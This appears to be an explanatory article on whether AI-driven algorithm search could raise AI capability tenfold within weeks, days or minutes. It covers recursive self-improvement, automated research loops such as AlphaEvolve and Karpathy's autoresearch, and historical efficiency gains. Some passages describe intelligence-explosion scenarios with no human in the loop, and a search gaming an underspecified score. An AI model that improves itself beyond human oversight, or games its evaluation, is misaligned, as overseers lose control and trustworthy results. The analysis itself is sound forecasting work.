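# Could a discovery of better algorithms make AI far more capable within weeks, days or minutes?

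## What exactly is claimed, and how fast would it be?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something. An AI system's algorithms largely determine how much capability its developers get from a given stock of computer chips, so better algorithms can make AI more capable without new hardware. Some researchers argue that AI systems could search for better algorithms themselves, and that the results could raise AI capability tenfold or more within weeks or days. In the most extreme version of this claim, the increase takes minutes because no human is involved.

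### The terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train such a model by having a computer adjust the parameters repeatedly until the model does well on its training material. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Both stages use compute, which can mean either the number of calculations or the hardware that performs them.

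Saving compute on inference has a different effect from saving it on training. If inference needs a tenth of the compute, the same chips can run ten copies of a model instead of one. If training needs a tenth of the compute, developers can use the original amount to train a model that would previously have needed ten times as much. This gives them a more capable model, but not more copies of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate cases in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (R&D is research and development). More copies and more capable copies both add to the labour available for AI research, but it is unclear how many extra copies would match a given gain in capability.

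Effective compute measures better algorithms and more hardware on one scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so an algorithm that reaches the same capability with half the calculations doubles effective compute on the same hardware. The "tenfold" in the claim makes most sense as a tenfold increase in effective compute. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and a factor of 100 is two.

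There is no agreed measure of intelligence, so a tenfold gain in effective compute can't be converted into a multiple of intelligence. Tom Davidson gave a rough sense of what such a gain is worth in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His best guess was that training an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. That gap is four factors of ten, and a tenfold gain would cover one of them.

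Gains made on a fixed stock of chips are usually called "software progress", which covers more than better algorithms. Epoch AI and Chan and colleagues both count better training data as software progress, so figures for its speed include some gains that come from data rather than algorithms.

### Good's argument and the missing clock

The idea that machines might improve machines, with each improvement helping to produce the next, is older than any system that could do it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The version people still quote comes from the statistician I. J. Good.

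Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would then leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, quotes the passage with this condition, which shorter quotations drop.

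The design step has to repeat, a requirement that is only implicit so far but that Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building AI. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include systems that edit their own files, systems that build entirely new ones, cases where humans still do almost all the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement is thus a kind of process, and an intelligence explosion is only one of its possible results.

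Good's argument contains no time scale. It does not depend on how long a machine takes to design its successor, or on how much better the successor is. Even if each design took ten years, it would still follow that human intelligence ends up far behind, only later. Good thought the first such machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but that only dates the start of the explosion. CeSIA's *1.6 Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, makes the same distinction between "timelines" (how long until advanced AI exists) and "takeoff speed" (how quickly things change after that).

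An earlier essay comes nearest to a tempo. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Medicine and other pressing problems would then make "giant strides every month", and a note explains "explosive" as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. The months belong to the science that the machines would do, however. Good attached no duration to the redesign of the machines. (His guess for when all this would happen was 1978.)

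In the 1962 version, the machine also asks for more hardware, which somebody must build. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, whereas developers can use improved software for further research almost immediately. A claim about weeks or days therefore has to be about software.

### One large discovery, or many in a row

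A jump could come about in two quite different ways, and arguments about it often slide from one to the other.

The first is a single discovery that makes AI far more capable by itself. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the possibility that one insight separates mere pattern matching from true intelligence, and that whoever finds it takes AI from far below the human level to that level or beyond in one step. This doesn't depend on research speeding up. It does require that such an algorithm exists, that a human or an AI finds it, and that developers can put it to use quickly.

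In the second, each discovery can be modest. If gains multiply, about 24 improvements of 10 per cent each make a factor of ten. But they would have to arrive extraordinarily fast, and the proposed reason they would is feedback. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav describes the feedback in terms of search. The more intelligent a system becomes, the better it can search the space of possible algorithms, including those that would make it more intelligent. Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, which economists express in a single number, the returns to research effort, or *r*.

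A formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* shows the difference. In the summary given by *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to one of its chapters,

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by effort. A single giant discovery is a moment of very low recalcitrance, when a little effort buys a great deal. A chain of discoveries works through the top of the fraction, because every improved system adds to the effort.

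A single discovery and a chain of improvements can also combine. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, describes a scenario called "foom" that was common in discussions a decade or two ago. A small team builds a system that needs very little compute, and it improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in "days, weeks, maybe months". The small team and low compute suggest one key discovery, while the self-improvement is a chain.

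The choice of starting point matters more for a single discovery than for a chain of them. A two-year search might turn up one algorithm that gives a tenfold improvement and takes an afternoon to install. The improvement then took less than a day if measured from the discovery, but two years if measured from the start of the search. The end point matters too, because a new training method doesn't improve capabilities until someone has trained a model with it. On the strict reading of the claim, the time runs from when AI systems take up the search to when a system ten times better is in use.

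### Weeks, days and minutes

Bostrom sorted the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence into three speeds: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A transition lasting weeks falls between moderate and fast. His fast category also includes time scales that require very different assumptions about people.

If the jump happened within weeks, people could still take part. Researchers could review one day's results, choose the next day's direction and approve a large test, as long as AI systems did nearly all the coding, experiments and analysis in between. If it happened within a few days, the search could not wait for people to judge each result. It would have to continue overnight and without pausing for the meetings that staff hold now. People could set the goal beforehand, watch, and perhaps stop the process. This amounts to full automation,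 where AI systems can do all the work of AI research without human researchers.

If the gains came within minutes, people would struggle even to watch the process, since reading the write-up of one experiment may take ten minutes. This version of the claim assumes that no human takes part in the loop of proposing a change, testing it and putting the new version into service. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. A tenfold gain in ten minutes also requires either a generation time far below ten minutes or a single trip that produces the whole gain.

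Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. The estimate is based on a 2025 study by Ho, Denain and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, then used it to estimate how fast algorithms become more efficient. At that rate, a tenfold gain, or about 3.3 doublings, takes 15 months, roughly 455 days. Dividing 455 days by the proposed length of the jump gives the speed-up over the current rate that the claim requires.

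| Time for a tenfold gain | One 10 per cent improvement every | Multiple of the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months (present trend) | 19 days | 1 |
| 6.5 weeks | 45 hours | 10 |
| 4 weeks | 28 hours | 16 |
| 1 week | 7 hours | 65 |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 455 |
| 10 minutes | 25 seconds | 65,000 |

The multiples are averages over the whole jump. If each discovery sped up the next, progress would start slower than the average and end faster. For a single discovery, the last column is better read as the size of the jump than as a speed, because a tenfold gain delivers 15 months of ordinary progress at once.

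The starting figure is uncertain. A doubling every 4.5 months is a little over sixfold a year, while the best guess in Epoch AI's article is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. At fiftyfold a year, a tenfold jump takes seven months, and making it within a week needs 31 times the present pace instead of 65. At twofold a year, it needs about 173 times the present pace. Using either end of that range therefore changes every row by a factor of two or three, whereas shortening the time from a week to ten minutes changes the required pace by a factor of 1,000.

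### The weaker claim that most current papers make

"Intelligence explosion" now usually means something slower than the jump in the table's lower rows. Chan and colleagues define it as years of advances compressed into "months or less". That definition allows for days, but their worked example concerns weeks. They calculate that, if recent estimates of *r* held and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a factor of ten would take about six and a half weeks, as shown in the table's second row.

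Other well-known forecasts are similar. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued, in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, that automated research could yield five or more orders of magnitude of effective compute in a year. Even this forecast, which people regard as very aggressive, averages about ten weeks for each factor of ten. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automation to fit a great deal of progress "into a single year". According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, people initially discussed whether the change could happen literally overnight, but few now find that plausible, and the discussion is now about months.

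People use one name for at least three claims. The first is that AI will speed up AI research. This would be true if a laboratory doubled its pace and then stayed there, but the laboratory would still need seven and a half months for a tenfold gain. The second is that progress will keep accelerating. If each tenfold gain took half as long as the one before, starting from 15 months, the seventh would be the first to take about a week, and it would begin after nearly two and a half years and a millionfold gain. The third is that AI could become far more capable within weeks, days or minutes. This is a stronger claim than the other two because it requires either a speed-up of 16 to 65,000 times or one discovery large enough to make the speed of research irrelevant.

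## How can a computer find better algorithms by searching for them?

A computer can discover algorithms by trial and error. It proposes a candidate, runs it, scores the result, keeps the candidate if it did well, and bases the next proposal on what it has kept. The search doesn't require an explanation of why a candidate works, but it needs a score that a computer can calculate without waiting for a person's opinion.

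### The loop, step by step

Suppose the goal is to train a small language model faster, and someone has already written a training program that works. An automated search could go like this:

1. Propose a candidate. Copy the program and change something, such as how strongly the model's parameters respond to each mistake.
2. Test it. Run the changed program for a fixed time, say five minutes.
3. Score it. Measure how well the resulting model predicts text that was not in its training material, and express that as one number.
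4. Select. Keep the candidate if its number beats the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat, starting from the best version.

Many systems keep a pool of good programs instead of a single best one, since a program that scores slightly worse now may lead to a better one later. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides such a system into a generator, which proposes candidates, and an evaluator, which scores them. The user typically supplies the evaluator, which defines what counts as better, and the loop can then run unattended. The search will also exploit anything the user forgot to specify, so if the score rewards only speed, the winner may be a fast program that gives wrong answers.

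### Why trying everything fails

Strictly speaking, brute-force search means testing every possible candidate. This is hopeless even for very short programs. A program of 20 instructions, each chosen from 60 possibilities, can take 60²⁰ forms, or about 4 × 10³⁵. At 100 million tests a second, testing them all would take more than 10²⁰ years, which is billions of times the age of the universe. Faster computers barely help, because a machine 60 times as fast could only cover programs one instruction longer in the same time.

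The total count overstates the difficulty, though, because a search only has to find one good program and there may be many. The difficulty depends on how common good programs are, which *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured by generating programs at random. The easiest task was to learn to predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs, and the programs could use only the instructions that a known solution needs. Even so, only about one random program in 10 million did better than a standard hand-written method. Good programs for other trivial tasks were as rare as one in 10¹². When the relationship to be learned was no longer a simple sum, random search found nothing.

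Search is far easier when partly correct programs earn partial credit. If each correct instruction in the 20-instruction program raised the score by itself, a search could find the instructions one at a time, with at most 60 tests for each and 1,200 in total. Real programs require somewhere between 1,200 and 10³⁵ tests, because some instructions help alone and others only in combination. Guided search, which uses earlier results or a trained model to choose what to test next, works to the extent that partly correct programs score better than wrong ones.

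### Evolution from an empty program

The search method in *AutoML-Zero* imitates natural selection. Each candidate was a small program with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from errors. Real and colleagues deliberately limited the instructions to mathematical operations that people learn by the end of high school, leaving out anything specific to machine learning. The first programs were all empty. In each cycle, the search picked about ten programs at random from its pool, copied the best one, usually made one random change to the copy, and removed the oldest program. The change could insert or delete an instruction, randomize all the instructions in one part, or alter one instruction's inputs.

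The main task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures. Real and colleagues shrank the pictures further, which let them test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core. They ran 10,000 such processes for five days, enough to test roughly 10¹³ programs at those rates. The best evolved program classified 84.06 per cent of the original pictures correctly, against 82.22 per cent for a simple hand-designed neural network that they had tuned with the same amount of compute.

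This is a small gain over a weak baseline. The programs could not include convolution, a technique that was crucial to the best image-recognition models of the time. The experiment is interesting because evolution arrived at several techniques that researchers had taken decades to develop. In an easier version, where only the necessary operations were available, it built a neural network with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change. On the simplest task, evolution was about five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew as tasks became harder.

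### Language models make better guesses

Most random changes to a program are useless or break it. A language model trained on a lot of code can instead suggest changes that a competent programmer might try. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built FunSearch on this idea in 2023. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as the first demonstration that functions written by language models can help discover new, provably correct knowledge about an open scientific problem. FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20 lines, drew millions of samples from a small language model, and found new mathematical objects.

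AlphaEvolve, its successor, works on whole files with hundreds of lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one cycle of the search. The system picks a program to improve from its database, along with others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and a description of the problem. A language model writes an edit, and the system applies the edit, then tests and stores the resulting program. A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a stronger one occasionally supplies better ones. Testing can go in stages, so that only candidates that pass the tests needing little computation go on to those needing more.

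AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best general method had needed 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving programs that search for such methods. One of these programs took 15 successive changes to develop. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

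From one system to the next, the number of candidates fell and the computing time available to test each one rose. *AutoML-Zero* needed around 10¹³ candidates, with less than a thousandth of a second for each. FunSearch needed millions, with up to 20 minutes on one processor for each. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands, with about 100 compute-hours for each. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but the trend is what one would expect if better guesses reduce the number of tests needed. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did better as the language model inside it improved. This matters for any feedback loop, because a better model then improves the search for better algorithms.

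In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, applied the method to the training of a language model. His project, autoresearch, follows the five-step loop above almost exactly. An AI agent edits the training code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again (Karpathy, 2026). *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or one in every 35 attempts. *AutoML-Zero*'s random programs had a much harder task, since they had to get a whole algorithm right at once, but a search that succeeds once in 35 attempts can run much longer tests than one that succeeds once in 10 million.

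Some critics told Karpathy that he had only rediscovered AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning that includes *AutoML-Zero*. Karpathy replied that earlier methods were far weaker, because this agent writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and can look things up on the internet. Both seem right, because the agent is a new source of proposals for an old loop.

The approach has since spread. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Aster* (2026) worked on a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation as fast as possible on a particular chip. That operation is part of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Starting from the best program of an earlier 94-step run, Aster needed 70 further steps to cut the running time to 1,114 millionths of a second, 4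 per cent below a rival system's 1,161. *CAKE* (August 2026) reported an average speed-up of 1.33 times for one kernel across four problem sizes. A second kernel ended up 1.14 times as fast as its first working version.

### A faster part and a faster whole

Most of these gains are gains on one component, and they shrink when measured on the whole process. Novikov and colleagues give both figures for one case. AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix-multiplication kernel by 23 per cent on average, and this shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. The two figures fit together through a simple formula. If a component takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

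new time ÷ old time = 1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*

With *s* = 1.23 and a total saving of 1 per cent, *f* is about 5 per cent, so even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent of the training time. To make training ten times as fast, a search would have to speed up components that take up at least 90 per cent of the training time.

Other results in the same paper follow the pattern. A kernel for attention, a central operation in current language models, became 32 per cent faster in one configuration. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines frees up 0.7 per cent of the computing resources in Google's data centres, which is a small share but worth a lot of money at that scale. The clearest gain was in labour. Automated experiments took days to do work on the Gemini kernel that used to take engineers several months.

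A better learning method isn't limited in this way, because it can shorten the whole training run. Karpathy's experiment is therefore more relevant than the kernels, because the agent could change the training recipe. When Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, training time fell by 11 per cent. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, reports a fall from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A contributor had just cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a different training dataset, so that one change saved more time than the 20 combined.

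If every two-day run produced another 11 per cent gain, about 20 runs would multiply the gains to a factor of ten in 40 days, which would roughly fit the claim about weeks. But later runs may find less, because earlier runs will already have improved the code. The training program was also only 630 lines long, and Karpathy acknowledged that the work is "a lot more complex at scale".

In these examples the search improves something other than itself. Karpathy's agent adjusted a much smaller model than the one it ran on. AlphaEvolve did shorten the training of the model family that powers it, but only by 1 per cent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. It points out that a system can keep producing better results without its improver getting better at producing improvements. An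 explosion requires the improver to get better too.

### What a test costs

How fast a search can go depends heavily on how much computation each test takes. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day.

| Operations per test | Tests completed |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 35 million a day |
| 10¹⁹ | 350,000 a day |
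| 10²¹ | 3,500 a day |
| 10²³ | 35 a day |
| 10²⁵ | one every three days |

A test of 10¹⁷ operations would take one of these chips about four minutes, so it is close in size to Karpathy's five-minute runs. A test of 10²⁵ operations, which is a large training run, would take the whole cluster 69 hours even if the chips shared the work perfectly.

Testing ideas in stages saves a lot of computation. The cluster could try a million ideas at 10¹⁷ operations each, then retest the best thousand at 10²⁰ and the best ten at 10²². Each stage uses 10²³ operations, and all three together take about two hours. If the developers then confirmed the winner at 10²⁵ operations, that one test would take up 97 per cent of the total time. They could skip it only if they trusted the small tests to predict results at large scale, and small tests often fail to do so.

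The daily totals also include many tests that run at the same time. With one chip per test, 35 million small tests in a day are 100,000 parallel tests repeated about 350 times. An idea that takes 15 changes, each building on the last, could emerge within about an hour. One that takes 1,000 such changes needs nearly three days, and extra chips would shorten this only if they made each test faster. Novikov and colleagues likewise warn that long evaluations limit how many consecutive changes a search can make, unless each evaluation can itself run in parallel.

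### Is AI research like mathematics?

Recent AI results in mathematics make persistent search look very powerful. In October 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks persistent search will be even more useful in AI research. He accepts that progress has been concentrated in parts of mathematics where answers are easy to verify, and quotes Ord's remark that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

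The next step in the argument is that mathematicians and AI laboratories have different goals. Mathematicians want to extend human understanding, so a new concept like group theory is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI laboratories want training methods that work, even without an elegant theory of why, and deep learning has advanced for about 15 years without much new theory. Testing thousands of ideas would therefore be enormously valuable in AI research, but less so in mathematics. According to Patel, this work also suits current models, whose main strengths are being extremely persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

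Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention as a way to move information across long sequences and run more of the training in parallel. On this view, a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found the transformer sooner.

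Another point in favour of the comparison, which Patel doesn't mention, is that the search can build on small improvements to a training method. If a change makes training 2 per cent more efficient, the score goes up. An almost correct proof, by contrast, may be worth nothing, and it can be hard to tell how close it is to a correct one.

Patel's argument is strongest for ideas whose benefits show up in small runs, and much weaker for those that need large ones, because checking a training method can take more work than finding it. Proofs are different. Finding one can take an enormous amount of work, but once someone has written it out formally, a computer can usually check it with a tiny fraction of that work. In the 88 hours that the Millennium problem took, the imaginary cluster above could finish one test of a training method at 10²⁵ operations and would not have time for a second.

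Training results are also noisy, whereas a proof is either valid or not. Two runs of the same program with different random starting values will usually end with slightly different scores. If a search tried 35 million worthless changes and the scores followed a bell curve, the luckiest change would beat the original by more than five times the typical variation. Repeating the test would show that this was luck. A repeat takes almost no time if the test needs 10¹⁷ operations, but another three days if it needs 10²⁵.

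The transformer example also relies on hindsight. Someone who knows the answer can trace a short path to it from the ideas of 2015, but a search running then would have faced a very large number of other combinations that looked just as reasonable. We can't tell from the example how many of them it would have had to test. The example makes it plausible that researchers overlook valuable combinations for years, but it doesn't establish that a search would find them in days.

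### How well do models choose experiments?

If large tests are scarce, it matters which ones a system chooses to run. Researchers call the skill of choosing well "research taste". In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from their results. They built eight open-ended AI research tasks, which cover work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In an example they published but did not use in the benchmark, the task is to search a pool of 5 billion words and word fragments in nine languages and pick the best 500 million for training a small model.

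Jaffe and Sherburn split the work to separate judgement from programming skill. The model under evaluation only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, which was the same for every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and the same amount of computing, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

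The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert's. Among leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

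This gives the claim about days some support, but only a limited amount. At 2.3 times the efficiency, a search that would take an expert 40 hours of computing takes about 17. A few more doublings would cut that to an hour or two, if the trend continued. However, the quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of accelerating. Models are getting much faster at reaching results that a good human could reach, but are improving more slowly at surpassing them.

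Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the final submissions with the existing literature to judge how original the ideas were. Most of the better submissions combined known components, some modified a component, and none contained a new one. A further check of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs found no new components either. The human experts did not invent anything by this standard, and 72 per cent of their submissions were also combinations. The tasks may not call for invention, or 40 hours on one chip may be too little for it. Either way, the benchmark supports Patel's picture of progress through recombination, but provides no evidence about the single radical discovery that some versions of the claim require.

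Another way to save compute is to predict an experiment's result instead of running it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same run, and asked for the next score. Random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. Models have closed about half the gap between that limit and the accuracy of simply guessing that the score won't change. On the current trend, they would close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030. If they also reached that accuracy for large experiments, the compute needed for testing would matter much less, but the experiments in this study all fit on one chip.

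The tasks were also unusually easy to score. Scoring a submission typically took under ten minutes, and the models could see their scores, whereas researchers at the leading laboratories often have to invent their own measure of progress. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from the models. Relative to experts who could still see their scores, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run, the models responded by building their own test sets, but the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

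## How much have past algorithmic discoveries been worth?

A search for better algorithms can make AI ten times better only if there are tenfold improvements to find. The best evidence of whether such improvements exist is the progress that algorithmic research has already produced, which several groups have tried to measure.

### How researchers measure an efficiency gain

The efficiency gain from a new training method is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new one needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), so the new method needs *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) to match what the old one does with *C*. This definition allows for a method that is twice as efficient in a small training run and 50 times as efficient in a large one.

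Measuring the progress of the whole field is harder, because nobody can afford to retrain every old model at every size. Researchers instead collect the release dates, training compute and test scores of existing models. They can then pick a level of performance and see how quickly the compute needed for it falls, or fit a statistical model to all the data. Both methods have little data to work with, because developers often keep their training compute secret and most tests soon become too easy. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

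The usual historical figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. As Gundlach and colleagues summarise it, efficiency doubled about every eight months and rose roughly 22,000-fold in total. The study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, a doubling about every 4.5 months, also includes some gains from later stages. That estimate ranges from twofold to fiftyfold a year across families of models.

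*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower measure, the amount of training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2 | 2.5× | 30 months |
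| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), pretraining | 3× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), mostly pretraining | 6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 10× | 12 months |

Tenfold gains are therefore common, but each has taken a year or more. The rate is very uncertain. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of as much as nine. The assumption looks wrong, because *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' own techniques can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 per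 cent of the uncertainty about whether software progress can keep accelerating by itself, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve 24 per cent.

### Did progress come in jumps?

A smooth trend may be the average of many small steps or of a few very large ones. To find out which, Gundlach and colleagues tried to attribute the gains from 2012 to 2023 to specific innovations.

The researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the way the model keeps track of word order or the rule for adjusting its parameters. For each change, they measured the compute needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most improvements reduced it by a factor of less than 1.5, and only a handful came close to 2. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM, the standard kind of language model before the transformer,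 gives 21.7, but a model that combined them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. If small improvements usually overlap this much, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 36 improvements of 10 per cent each, instead of the 24 needed without overlap.

This left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By contrast, the components researchers added to the transformer after 2017 helped about equally at every size.

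Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the compute of a notable model in 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, counted in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other innovations in the calculation | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

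The second row concerns how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, many minor innovations, or errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference.

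At least one past idea was worth more than a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may be another case. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the early ones were worth roughly a tenfold gain in training compute on science and mathematics tests, although they also need much more compute to run. Reasoning training is a form of post-training, which starts from an existing model, so it is relevant to the claim that a discovery could make AI far more capable within days.

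However, much of the transformer's measured gain came later, as developers trained larger models. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with it, without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues show how this can be misleading with an example in which developers train ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

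Some of the gains in the historical trend needed more chips, so a jump on a fixed stock of chips would be harder than the trend suggests. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rising compute may account for some of the progress attributed to software. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold there, while the algorithmic progress that developers shared was worth a factor of 7.5. Cunningham and colleagues take a rate of 1.5 times a year for small models from Gundlach's work. If efficiency on fixed hardware improved only that fast, a tenfold gain within a week would need nearly 300 times the normal pace, rather than 65 times.

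The evidence for this is only suggestive. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ calculations, so the results for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done little such work on LSTMs. Dependence on scale also can't easily explain why AI improved during a recent year when training compute grew little.

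### What a search on small models would miss

An automated search needs small tests if it is to try many ideas, so it matters whether good ideas look good at small scale.

The transformer would have passed a test the size of Karpathy's five-minute runs, which use around 10¹⁷ calculations. According to Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the same trend continued downwards, though, the two designs would be equally efficient at about 10¹³ calculations and the LSTM would be more efficient below that, so a search that relied on tests that small would have discarded the most valuable idea of the period.

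The rule for balancing model size and data is a worse case, because small tests led to a wrong recommendation for large models rather than just overlooking an improvement. The corrected rule makes almost no difference at the scales that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the difference grows at larger scales. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to those small experiments, and it took two years for someone to publish the correction.

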